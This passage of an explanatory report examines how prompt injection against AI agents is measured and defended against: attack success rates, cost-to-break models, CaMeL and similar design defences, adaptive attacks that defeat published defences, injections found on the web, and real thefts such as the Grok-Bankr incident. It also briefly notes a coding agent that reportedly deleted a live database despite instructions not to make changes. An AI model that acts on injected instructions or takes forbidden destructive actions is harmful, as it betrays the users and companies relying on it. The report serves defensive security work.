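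Some of these difficulties matter less for prompt injection than for jailbreaks. Rando and colleagues accept that a tester can often check directly whether an agent sent an unauthorised email. The unlimited choice of attacks is still a problem for both prompt injection and jailbreaks. They wrote that human experts still found worse attacks than programs did, but according to Nolan, OpenAI has since reported that its automated attacker found strategies its human testers had missed. Neither method guarantees that testers have found the worst case.

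Rando and colleagues also grant that newer models may be harder to attack on average. They are concerned about the worst case, which they think has barely improved. Suppose that 10% of test attacks succeed against one agent and 1% against another, but a skilled attacker can write text that nearly always works against either. The second agent then protects users better only against less skilled attackers. That extra protection is useful while most injections on the web are unsophisticated, but it could disappear once skilled attackers start selling their methods.

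Rando and colleagues still want researchers to measure. For scientific work, they recommend narrower problems with clear rules, on which teams can compare methods. For real systems, they consider a demonstrated attack valuable when the potential harm is clear, even if nobody can quantify that harm.

### Measuring the attacker's cost

These arguments refute the claim that a low failure rate makes a system secure, but they don't rule out more modest claims, such as the ratings given to safes. American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide* explains that in the test for the TL-15 rating, two skilled testers study the manufacturer's drawings and then attack the safe. The safe passes if they can neither open the door nor make a hole of at least six square inches within 15 minutes, counting only the time they spend using their tools. ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2005) specifies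 a test attack on the door and front face for this class, so the rating does not cover an attack through the back. The owner of such a safe knows that burglars can open it eventually, and can compare the 15 minutes with the time guards take to arrive.

Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, proposed a comparable measure for software, the "cost to break", which is the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability. Cryptographers already estimated the cost of breaking a cipher with the cheapest equipment and the best known methods. A system that costs at least $1,000 to break can protect $100 from a thief who wants money, provided the thief cannot spread the cost over ten or more thefts.

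Schechter suggested using rewards to measure the cost of breaking a system. If a company pays a tester $5,000 for a working attack, a criminal could presumably have bought it for the same price, so the cost to break is at most $5,000. To establish a minimum, the developer offers $5,000 for every new flaw and repairs each one until the reports stop. The developer can then claim that breaking the system costs at least $5,000. This assumes that anyone who could find a flaw for less knows about the reward and would rather claim it than exploit the flaw.

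Prompt injection makes the minimum hard to establish. A developer can train a model to resist a reported attack but cannot be sure that every variant of that attack will fail, so the reports may never stop. The maximum is still informative, because one cheap attack shows that an agent is cheap to break.

Attacks on software are also easier to reuse than attacks on safes. A burglar has to spend time on every safe, whereas a criminal who has found an effective email can send it to thousands of people. If it costs $F$ to find the attack and $s$ to send it once, and each email has a probability $p$ of earning the criminal $g$, then sending it to $n$ people makes a profit when

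$$n(pg - s) > F$$

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the attack costs $5,000 to find and one cent to send, and that a success earns $100. The criminal breaks even after about 5,050 emails at a success rate of 1%, and after about 55,600 at 0.1%. The lower rate gives the developer more time to notice the attack, but only a rate of 0.01% or lower would make it unprofitable however many emails the criminal sent. A defender who measured only the cost of finding the attack would miss this difference, because that cost is the same at every success rate.

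Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, had earlier treated the attacker's effort as a matter of probability. Reliability engineers measure how long a machine runs before it fails. Time is a poor measure of security because a system that nobody attacks may never suffer a breach. Littlewood and colleagues replaced time with effort, which can include money, hours, skill and practice on another system. If $E$ is the effort needed for the next breach, the function

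$$R(e) = P(E > e)$$

gives the probability that the system withstands an attack on which someone spends effort $e$. This allows for Willison's persistent attacker, since the probability of holding out falls as the effort grows. For language models, testers might measure effort in attempts, in computing costs or in the hours an expert needs to find a jailbreak.

Testers need to measure different kinds of effort on one scale and specify what kind of attacker they have in mind. They also need enough breaches to estimate the curve, which is why Littlewood and colleagues suggested starting with systems that need only modest security. The attacker's reward also matters because it affects how much effort they will spend.

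The curve is hard to estimate because attackers can learn from failed attempts, such as by ruling out half of all possible passwords, and may invent methods that nobody had imagined. Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, used intrusion experiments to study how attackers progress. They proposed that attackers first learn about the system, then try standard attacks and finally invent new ones, and that most successes come from standard attacks.

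During the standard phase, the times between breaches followed an exponential distribution. The chance of a breach in the next hour therefore does not depend on how long the attacker has been working, so a single average can summarise the system's resistance. Other intrusion data fit different distributions better, so the pattern may not be general. Testers who stop when they run out of standard attacks learn little about how the system would withstand new ones.

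### The charge of false comfort

Publishing an accurate failure rate could still do harm if it encouraged people to take more risks. Suppose the success rate of attacks falls from 8% to 1%, and a company responds by giving its agent ten times as many tasks that expose it to attacks. The company would then suffer 25% more successful attacks.

Verendel noted in *Some Problems in Quantified Security* that people do not always handle numerical information rationally, and used theory and calculations to study how this might affect two kinds of security decision. This work makes it plausible that published figures give buyers of AI agents false comfort, but does not show that they do. Companies can also create false comfort without publishing any figures. Schechter recalled that Oracle heavily promoted its products as "unbreakable", but new vulnerabilities then came to light.

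To test the charge, researchers could give security managers the same description of an agent and its possible losses, then randomly assign them to see no rate, only the attack success rate, or the rate together with the attacker's access and number of tries. The charge would gain support if managers who saw only the rate gave the agent excessive access more often than those who saw no rate. If the added details removed this effect, developers could keep publishing rates as long as they included those details. Records of real losses would be stronger evidence than an experiment, but if successful attacks are rare, researchers would need records from a very large number of companies.

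## The case for limiting damage by design

Many people who distrust failure rates would rather design systems in which a hijacked agent can do little harm. They assume that some text will eventually fool the model, and ask what the agent could then do. That depends on the agent's tools and permissions, which do not change with the attacker's skill.

Willison calls the most dangerous combination of powers the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker may have written, and a way to communicate with the outside world. An attacker needs all three to steal data, so removing any one of them blocks the theft. One connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, had all three because it could read public bug reports, open private code and publish proposed changes. Companies that learned of such holes in their products usually blocked the outside communication,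 which takes some care because an agent can leak data just by loading an image or showing the user a link. People who combine tools from several makers have no company to do this for them, and Willison advises them to avoid the combination altogether.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this advice into a rule for developers. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of the three properties that the FAIR Institute also checks: reading untrusted content, reaching sensitive data or systems, and changing things or sending messages outside. Because the third property includes changing things, the rule also covers attacks that delete files rather than steal them. An email assistant could comply by reading only messages from trusted senders, working without real data, or sending only messages that go to trusted recipients or that a person has checked. An agent that needs all three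 properties must be supervised, usually by a person who approves its actions.

David C recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. The rule came out of a conversation between Willison and Baibhav Bista. In OpenAI's test with the resignation letter, the sender of the hostile email had no right to send mail from the employee's account. Under the rule, an agent that had read the email would have lost that right too, so it could not have sent the letter, however persuasive the email was. It also could not have sent the out-of-office reply, unless it had done so before opening the inbox.

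Some attacks, like the invoice email that Barracuda examined, get around such limits by deceiving the person who reads the agent's output. An assistant that can only read mail and show summaries follows the Rule of Two, but an employee who trusts a fake task in the summary may still pay the criminal. Meta acknowledges that its rule does not address misinformation in an agent's replies and counts this among the less serious consequences, though a diverted payment could be expensive.

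### Planning before reading

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents built on today's models can offer reliable guarantees. They propose more limited agents, all designed so that once an agent reads untrusted text, that text cannot trigger any action with harmful side effects.

"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" describes six ways to limit the damage that malicious instructions can do. For example, if an agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department, a separate model can read each file and answer only whether it is an invoice. Instructions hidden in a file can then cause that file to be sent to the accounts department, but they cannot make the agent send other files. Similarly, a car dealer's chatbot can turn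 a customer's request into a database search and delete the request before writing a reply, so the customer's wording cannot make it offer a discount.

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published CaMeL, which takes the separation further. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains it using the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and remind him of tomorrow's meeting.

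1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program in a restricted version of the programming language Python: fetch the last email, extract Bob's address, send the reminder to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and labels it as untrusted.
3. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter stores the address without showing it to the privileged model.
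4. The address inherits the email's label because it came from the email. Labels record where a value came from and who may read it.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter applies a rule for that tool. The rule might allow trusted recipients and require the user's approval for anyone else.

Suppose the email contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. Only the quarantined model reads the instruction, and it cannot forward anything. At most, the instruction can make it return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Willison's two-model design from 2023 had no defence against this substitution. In CaMeL, the label on the address lets the interpreter stop the message or ask the user.

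CaMeL therefore guarantees that outside text cannot add a tool call to the program, and that a value taken from outside text reaches a tool only if the rules allow it. As with parameterised queries, the guarantee holds even for wordings that nobody has tried.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, list the user's request, the developer's instructions and the output of some tools among the things that CaMeL trusts. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, object that a criminal can trick a user into entering a harmful request, and that an outside observer may learn a secret from how long a program runs or how often it repeats a harmless step. The interpreter must also label every value correctly, and the rules must be right.

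### The cost in unfinished tasks

In *EvoSafeHarness*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared agents with and without their own adaptation of CaMeL on several benchmarks. AgentDojo has fairly predictable office tasks, while *AgentDyn* (2026) has longer, open-ended ones. DecodingTrust-Agent covers file handling, finance and telecom customer service. The figures are averages over three models for AgentDojo and AgentDyn, and over five for DecodingTrust-Agent.

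| Benchmark | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Injections succeeding without CaMeL | Injections succeeding with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 71.5% | 41.0% | 27.4% | 0% |
| *AgentDyn* | 73.3% | 0% | 12.8% | 0% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent | 83.1% | 69.7% | 40.4% | 31.1% |

On AgentDojo, the protection stopped every attack but reduced the number of completed tasks by more than two fifths. On AgentDyn, the protected agents completed no tasks. Some AgentDyn tasks require an agent to follow legitimate instructions in the material it reads, which is difficult for a program written before those instructions have been read. On DecodingTrust-Agent, most of the injections that succeeded without the protection still succeeded with it. The adaptation made no difference in the telecom tests, where the harmful actions used ordinary customer-service tools.

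These results partly reflect how Li and colleagues adapted CaMeL. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested the code that CaMeL's creators released. None of 629 AgentDojo attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 29 of 97 harmless tasks. Tallam and Miller give a completion rate of 67% for the original CaMeL. Results also depend on the choice of model and on preparation. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that the privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any, so developers first have to document the format of every output.

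A developer can also lose the protection by simplifying the design. *INFUSE* included a gate that kept CaMeL's principle of taking permissions only from the user's request but left out its two models and interpreter. The gate did not clearly reduce successful attacks. This result applies only to that gate, but it shows why a company should attack its own version rather than rely on the original's guarantee.

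GLM-5.2, one of the models in the AgentDojo tests, resisted every injection without protection. Adding CaMeL therefore prevented no successful attacks, and it reduced the share of tasks the model completed from 79.3% to 33.1%. CaMeL could still be useful, because the test used a single family of prepared attacks and a better attacker might have succeeded. But a company asked to give up more than half of an agent's work has good reason to find out how well the agent resists attacks without the protection.

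### Harm through permitted actions

An agent that operates a computer through its screen normally looks at the screen after each click to decide what to do next. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write the whole program beforehand, with branches for whatever the screen might show. The programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo. The protected agent retained up to 57% of a leading model's performance when a task counted as done if any of five attempts succeeded. With a single attempt, the figure was 28%.

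Content on the screen could not add actions to these programs, but it could influence which branch the interpreter took. In one test, an advertisement that imitated a cookie notice got the agent to click through to an attacker's site. CaMeL's rules are of little use here because a click might log in or delete a file, depending on its position. Foerster and colleagues tried checking the screenshot against the page's code and consulting a second model, but attacks got past both. They expect any defence against such deception to be probabilistic, which means developers will have to describe its strength with a success rate.

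In September 2026, Li and colleagues examined the harm that remained under their system, EvoSafeHarness. The system uses a language model to write a "harness", protective software around an agent. Each harness combines written policies with code that inspects tool calls and can block them. Li and colleagues produced a harness for each combination of five models and the three DecodingTrust-Agent settings, then tested the harnesses with 1,050 attacks not used in the design. Half of the attacks were in the user's request and half were in content that the agent read.

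Adding a harness reduced the number of successful attacks from 479 to 105, while the share of harmless tasks completed fell only from 83.1% to 79.8%. In one finance test, hidden text turned a user's order to buy 45 shares into an order to sell them. The harness did not detect the text, but it blocked the sale because the user had asked for a purchase.

Of the 105 remaining successes, 66 came from the user's own request, so only 39 of the 525 injections succeeded. Five of the 53 types of risk accounted for 54 of the 105:

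| Type of risk | Remaining successes |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to files | 16 |
| Using more access or data than the task needs | 12 |
| Acting without consent | 9 |
| Scams aimed at a finance firm's clients | 9 |
| Automated decisions without safeguards | 8 |

For 28 types, no attack succeeded. The scams aimed at clients succeeded in 9 of 15 runs, as often as without a harness. The user had asked the agent to email the client, so the tool and the recipient were correct, and the harm was in the content of the message. The 15 runs were three attacks against five models, which is too few for a precise rate. Still, a finance firm that saw only the overall success rate of 10% would not know that it needed someone to check messages to clients.

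### Faulty rules and hasty approvals

Someone has to write the rules and keep them up to date. Tallam and Miller expect companies with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. CaMeL's rules also cannot express some requirements. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that wants its agent to resolve or escalate every incident before finishing. CaMeL checks each tool call when it happens, so no single check can require a later step. The researchers' extension examines the whole program before it runs, but it rejects some safe programs.

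Other rules look right but fail in use. In one trial by Li and colleagues, a limit on the number of changes to telecom systems failed when the agent sent several requests at once, because they all passed the check before the counter updated. Another rule protected personal data only when the agent used tools with particular names. Li and colleagues normally had a separate model look for such mistakes before testing. Without this review, the harnesses did at least as well on the attacks used to develop them, but their scores on new tests (the percentage of tasks completed minus the percentage of attacks that succeeded) were 19.5 points lower on average. Developers will therefore tend to overrate rules they test only against the attacks they had in mind when writing them.

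Many rules require a person's approval as a final step. CaMeL's creators warned that frequent requests would tire users, and Willison recalls that even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues and Meta warn that people may approve unsafe actions without thinking. Tallam and Miller would reduce requests by letting agents read ordinary data freely, asking for quick confirmation of changes to the user's own files, and reserving the strictest checks for actions that are irreversible or visible to outsiders.

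None of these warnings includes a measured rate of mistaken approvals. A company could estimate its own by mixing harmless imitations of bad requests into the real ones. If staff approved 20% of the imitations, and real attacks were equally hard to spot, human review would stop 80% of attacks. The remaining risk would then depend on how often staff make mistakes instead of how often a model does, and staff may make mistakes more often as the number of requests grows.

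### Buyers who want all three powers

There is little public evidence on how many companies had adopted such designs by late 2026. Researchers were still adapting CaMeL to new uses that year. Foerster and colleagues applied it to computer use in January, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* extended it to groups of agents in October. The security company Sophos notes that the agent OpenClaw can run its tools in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits access to files and programs, but users have to switch this on. Willison reported in 2026 that Anthropic had made "auto mode", which leaves fewer actions for the user to approve, the default for several subscription plans of its coding agent Claude Code. Both defaults favour convenience over restriction, though they are weak evidence of adoption because careful companies can change them.

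Those who measure attack rates reply that many buyers want an agent that reads outside content, can access private data and acts on its own. Meta concedes that some sought-after uses, such as agents that work in the background, do not fit its rule easily. The rule is also meant to apply only until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, and nobody can tell when that has happened without measuring.

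The attack success rate also helps determine whether a restrictive design is worth the tasks it fails to complete. The earlier filter example used invented figures of hostile content in one task out of 100,000 and a loss of £1,000 per successful attack. With those figures and the AgentDojo success rate of 27.4%, an unprotected agent loses about 0.27p per task. The CaMeL adaptation completes 30.5 fewer tasks in every 100, so it saves money only if a completed task is worth less than about 0.9p. If a successful attack cost £1 million, that limit would rise to about £9. If, at that higher loss, only 0.5% of attacks succeeded against the unprotected agent, the limit would be about 16p.

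Neither advocates of measurement nor advocates of design trust the model alone to keep attackers out. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), written by the organisers of a large public attack competition that measured success rates for many models, says that training was not enough and calls for designs that restrict agents and isolate untrusted content. David C, who puts design first, also wants companies to log failed tool calls, since attackers will probably need several tries and the failures may reveal an attack early. Both groups would keep an agent away from any action whose misuse its owner could not tolerate.

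Willison advises against running an agent that has all three powers and works without supervision, even if it rarely falls for attacks in tests. A company that relies on the expected-loss calculation would run such an agent if each successful attack did little enough harm.

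## Do test results predict what real attackers achieve?

The expected-loss calculation requires the share of real attacks that succeed, but a test measures the share of the testers' attacks that succeed. The calculation understates the danger if testers try weaker attacks than a determined criminal would, and may overstate it if they know more about the defence than a criminal could find out.

### Attacks that adapt to the defence

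In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates close to zero. Many such tests use a fixed set of known attacks, or an automated attacker that has little computing power and does not adapt to the defence. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power and let them revise each attempt based on the result of the last. They also checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure that none had merely exploited errors in the automated scoring.

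| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds protective wording to the prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Every case tested |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
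| Protect AI | Filters text | Above 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filters text | Above 90% |
| Model Armor | Filters text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Runs a hidden check on the input | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 76% to 95% |

These rates cannot be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues mostly tested each one on the tasks its developers had used. Comparing one defence under weak and strong attacks is more informative. The developers of Meta-SecAlign reported a 2% success rate for the prepared attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark, but the adaptive attacks reached 96% in the same setting. For Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, the rate rose from as little as 1% to more than 95%.

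More than 500 people also attacked the defences in an online competition, and they broke through in every scenario. In a subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human participants 100%. The human figure combines the results of many people, so a single attacker's chances would be lower.

Fixed benchmarks can also reward crude defences. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* points out that in most of them the agent can work out its next steps from the user's request alone. A defence can then score well by refusing broadly, even though it would fail on tasks where the agent has to act on what it reads. *AgentDrift* (2026) cites earlier work in which a simple filter cut the attack success rate to zero on four public benchmarks. Its researchers concluded that the benchmarks needed strengthening.

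Collecting more attacks does not necessarily solve the problem. Zorz reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) that a large set of successful test attacks may be one attack repeated many times, and that training on more attacks had left agents easier to hijack.

### The same attack in a different place

Even without an adaptive attacker, a small change to a test can overturn its result. An agent reads a short description of each tool before deciding whether to use it, and reads the tool's output afterwards. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) put the same hostile text in either the output or the description of an attacker's tool, and kept everything else the same. They tested 13 models on AgentDojo's four groups of tasks, which cover banking, Slack messages, travel and office work.

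When the attack text moved from tool outputs to tool descriptions, 35 of the 78 pairs of models (44.9%) changed order. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half of the pairs, so knowing how the models ranked on outputs would have helped a buyer very little in predicting how they ranked on descriptions. The success rate of attacks on Gemini 3 Flash rose from 8.8% through outputs to 74.6% through descriptions, while the rate for GPT-4.1 fell from 54.9% to 6.8%.

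For most models, however, testing only the outputs missed little. Sakib and colleagues subtracted each model's success rate for outputs from the higher of its two rates. The average difference was 9.1 percentage points, but the median was 1.4, because Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 account for much of the average. A model's riskier location also tended to stay the same across groups of tasks. When the researchers used three groups to pick that location, their pick was correct for the fourth group 76.9% of the time.

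Attacks in tool descriptions matter only if an attacker can write a description, which usually means that somebody has connected the attacker's tool to the agent. A company that uses only its own tools can reasonably rely on the rate for attacks in tool outputs. If its staff can add tools from the internet, it needs both rates and must test its defences against both kinds of attack. Repeating the user's request, for example, protected models much better against attacks in outputs than against attacks in descriptions.

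Filters are similarly sensitive to test conditions. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) compared several kinds of detector and found that none was best on every set of test data. Results also depended on how many false positives the user would accept.

### Goals that resemble the user's task

Many tests check whether an injection can make a model do something unrelated to its task, such as print a particular word. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, suspected that models might reject such obvious departures but still accept small, harmful changes to an otherwise good answer. In their example, a user asks for an announcement of a 10 a.m. workshop. One injection tells the model to abandon the announcement, and another to write it with an 11 a.m. start.

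Gong and colleagues tested seven models on language tasks from ten datasets and on two agent benchmarks. They allowed three attacks per task and counted the task as a failure if at least one worked, leaving out errors the model also made without an injection. Every model was more vulnerable to attacks that stayed close to the user's task than to attacks with unrelated goals. In the language tasks, the difference in success rate was 9.3 to 35.8 percentage points when the attacker wanted an incorrect answer and 1.7 to 17.3 points when the attacker wanted a harmful one.

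Meta-SecAlign again did much worse than a standard test suggested. Attacks on its 70-billion-parameter version succeeded 3.2% of the time when they pursued unrelated goals, 36.7% when they sought incorrect answers and 18.4% when they sought harmful ones. Gong and colleagues had fixed the attacks in advance, so the higher rates did not require an attacker who adapted to the model. But a wrong starting time usually does less damage than a stolen password, so a higher success rate for incorrect answers does not necessarily mean proportionally higher losses.

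### How the setting and the scoring affect the rate

The agents in *INFUSE* ran commands in a computer terminal. The injections were in places an agent would look while working, including file names, settings files and program output. They were meant to make the agent steal data, tamper with files, gain extra privileges, disable safeguards or install untrustworthy software. On average, 19.6% of attacks succeeded, with rates for individual models ranging from 3.2% to 41.9%.

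Nearly two thirds of the attack runs had no added defence. In one comparison, security instructions in the agent's prompt reduced the attacks' average success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, although some models also completed fewer ordinary tasks. Nasr and colleagues broke defences that had performed even better against prepared attacks, so an adaptive attacker may succeed more than 14.3% of the time.

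The average also depends on what counts as a success. The 19.6% comes from a language model that read the record of each run and judged whether the injected text had influenced the agent's actions or decisions. The average was 15.4% when a program checked for concrete traces instead, such as altered files or network requests.

The measured success rate can depend heavily on what counts as a successful attack. In WASP, a 2025 test of web agents, injections diverted the agents in 17% to 86% of cases, but the agents completed the attacker's full goal in at most 16%. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), WASP's creators called this "security by incompetence", because the agents often failed to carry out attacks they had begun. A developer who counts only completed attacks may therefore see the rate rise as the agent becomes more capable, even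 if it is no easier to divert. Reporting both rates would show that the agent can be diverted before it becomes capable enough for criminals to exploit.

### What testers know that attackers may not

Testers usually have advantages that make attacks easier. Nasr and colleagues set out to learn whether each defence could fail, not how much effort that would take. When they attacked filters, their program received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which showed whether a revision had helped. A criminal who emails a stranger's agent may see no response unless the attack works.

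The MELON defence relies partly on attackers not knowing how it checks the agent, but attacks still succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge, compared with 95% with it. Even the less informed attacker could keep trying against the system. Criminals can do the same with a commercial agent, but would find it harder with a private agent that only a company's staff can use, so a test that allows unlimited practice is more realistic for the commercial agent.

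Attackers also benefit from knowing the user's task. The program that wrote the attacks for Gong and colleagues received the user's request, the relevant documents and a correct answer. Someone who hides text on a public web page has to guess what visitors will ask their agents to do, while a criminal who sends a false invoice to an accounts department can guess much more accurately.

### What injections on the public web look like

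Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, also searched for injections that other people had placed on the web. They checked 1.2 billion web addresses in a public archive from October 2025 for nearly 4,000 known phrases. After reviewing the matches, they confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about one address in 124,000. Two other sources, which scan computers connected to the internet, brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

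Most of the authors were not trying to rob anyone:

| Aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Expose automated visitors | 3,096 |
| Redirect the AI system for an unclear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 |
| Obtain confidential data | 13 |

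Some injections had more than one aim. Site operators had put about four fifths of the injections on their own pages. The wording was repetitive, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of all injections.

Many injections had been online for a long time. Khodayari and colleagues found archived copies of some pages from a year earlier, and 65.8% of those pages already contained an injection then. Other injections disappeared sooner, often because a job listing had expired or a form had changed.

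To test whether these injections worked, the researchers took 100 of them and asked 13 models to summarise the pages, presenting each page in four formats. The models followed the injected instructions in 81 of the 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 8.0%, when small models received the page as plain text, which removes the signs that a passage was hidden from human readers. Models that developers do not release for download had a rate of 0.6% across all formats. Some of the apparent resistance was failure to do the task, because about a fifth of the runs in which models received the page's full code ended in errors, mainly because the page was too long.

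The 1.6% is far below the rates in *INFUSE* or in the study by Nasr and colleagues, but it measures something different. The models only wrote summaries and had no tools to misuse. Searching for known phrases also finds the crudest injections most easily, and developers can readily train models to resist those. The archive contains no private emails and little from sites that require a login, and it would miss a page that shows its injection only to AI agents. A company therefore cannot simply use one in 124,000 as the share of hostile content in its risk equation. Its agent may read mostly email, or mostly popular websites, where Khodayari and colleagues found fewer injections.

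### Are the attackers getting better?

Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) describes a similar search of the same public archive. A program looked for common phrases, Google's Gemini model judged the purpose of each match, and people reviewed the results. They found pranks, attempts to influence search results, requests that AI agents stay away, and a small number of attempts to steal data or delete a user's files. Google thought the file-deleting instructions were unlikely to work. It did not find significant numbers of the advanced attacks that security researchers had published in 2025.

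Google measured the 32% rise in malicious injections over three months by repeating this search on several versions of the archive. If the number kept growing at that pace, it would triple in a year. Google did not publish the number, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or many thousands. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Forcepoint did find the same templates on several websites, which it took as a sign of organised tools.

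In March 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported more worrying findings. It had found websites with injections meant to obtain payments, leak information or destroy data. It had also found a page for a fraudulent product with an injection meant to get an AI system to approve the product's advertising. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which an attack of this last kind had succeeded against a working advertising checker. It could rarely see which injections worked, so it rated their severity by what the attacker intended.

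Injections that ask for data can come from companies as well as criminals. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reported in December that Alibaba Cloud would stop sending AI agents prompts that asked for local data and operating instructions. The company had used these prompts to combat abuse.

For now, most injections on ordinary web pages reuse a few templates, so tests with prepared attacks may predict what happens to an agent browsing those pages better than tests with adaptive attackers do. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can stop some unsophisticated attacks. A company with something worth stealing has more reason to expect attackers who study its agent.

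### Attacks that cost money

Researchers can avoid guessing what real attacks look like by testing an injection that a criminal has used. The security company Zscaler did this with a website that offered a fake programming library and contained hidden instructions for AI agents to pay a licence fee. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that Zscaler gave an agent a browser and a payment tool, then ran it with 26 different models, four of which paid. The criminal's cryptocurrency wallet had received some payments, but none matched the amount the site requested, so they do not show that any agent outside the test had paid the fee.

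Gemini 3 Flash was one of the four, although only 8.8% of attacks through tool outputs had succeeded against it in the tests by Sakib and colleagues. A low average success rate does little to protect a user whose agent reads one of the attack texts that work.

Attackers have also caused real losses. Bankr's AI bot carries out cryptocurrency trades when people write to it. In 2026, an attacker got xAI's chatbot Grok to publish a reply that Bankr's bot treated as an order, and the bot transferred about $200,000 out of a wallet linked to Grok. The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok* reports that, according to a Bankr developer, 80% of the money had come back. To prevent such attacks, Bankr had once stopped its bot from acting on Grok's replies, but it had not carried this protection over to the latest version. A test of the older version would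 have wrongly suggested that the newer one was safe from this attack.

On 19 May 2026, Bankr announced that an attacker had accessed 14 wallets, and promised to reimburse the owners. The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks As Platform Confirms Wallet Breach* (2026) put the loss at $170,000 or more. Yu Xian, founder of the security company SlowMist, blamed another manipulation of the link between Grok and Bankr. If Yu is right, the protection Bankr restored after the earlier theft did not stop this attack.

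However, the cause of the second theft is less certain than the loss. Yu's public explanation cited a reply from Bankr's bot, which may have lacked information about what happened. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) reports that one victim, Austen Allred, saw no sign of anyone else logging into the account and suspected that the attacker had obtained the wallet's private keys in some other way.

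*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, separates cases in which somebody suffered harm from demonstrations that harm was possible. In June 2025, researchers showed that an email containing a prompt injection could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a user's data. The registry lists this as a demonstration because no harm to a customer was documented. It lists as real harm a case in which a coding agent on the Replit platform deleted a company's live database, but the agent had reportedly ignored instructions not to make changes, so the case provides little evidence about prompt injection. Counting both as successful attacks would give a misleading estimate of how often prompt injection causes losses.

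### Why few reports are weak evidence of safety

The small number of confirmed losses might mean that agents resist attacks or that few attackers try, but it might also mean that most successful attacks never become public. This last explanation is hard to exclude because the user may see nothing suspicious after a successful injection. For example, an agent can send a file to a stranger and still complete its assigned task. In Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*, Adrien Merveille of the security company Check Point described an agent that reviewed an unnamed company's security logs. Attackers got it to stop recording their activity for a while.

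Even a victim who notices a loss may not be able to trace it to an injection. Tracing it requires a record of what the agent read as well as what it did, and the web page that contained the injection may have changed by the time anyone looks. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) found no standard for reporting security incidents involving AI agents, so companies that do identify the cause have no common way to report it.

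Known cases can also be unrepresentative. Smith (2026), in *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection*, describes two attempts to influence AI systems through court documents. In Brazil, the court's system detected and blocked an instruction that lawyers had put in a petition. In Connecticut, a man representing himself hid white text in his filings and lost the right to file electronically. That court said it did not use AI to review filings, so the text could not have influenced it. Both attempts became public because somebody found them, so a successful attempt that escaped notice would be missing from the known cases.

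A calculation shows how little one company's silence may reveal. In the earlier worked example, a company suffered about 18 successful attacks a year with a resistant agent and about 310 with a weak one. Suppose that each success has a one in 1,000 chance of becoming public, independently of the others. The probability of a year without any public report is then

$$(1 - 0.001)^{18} \approx 98\% \quad\text{or}\quad (1 - 0.001)^{310} \approx 73\%$$

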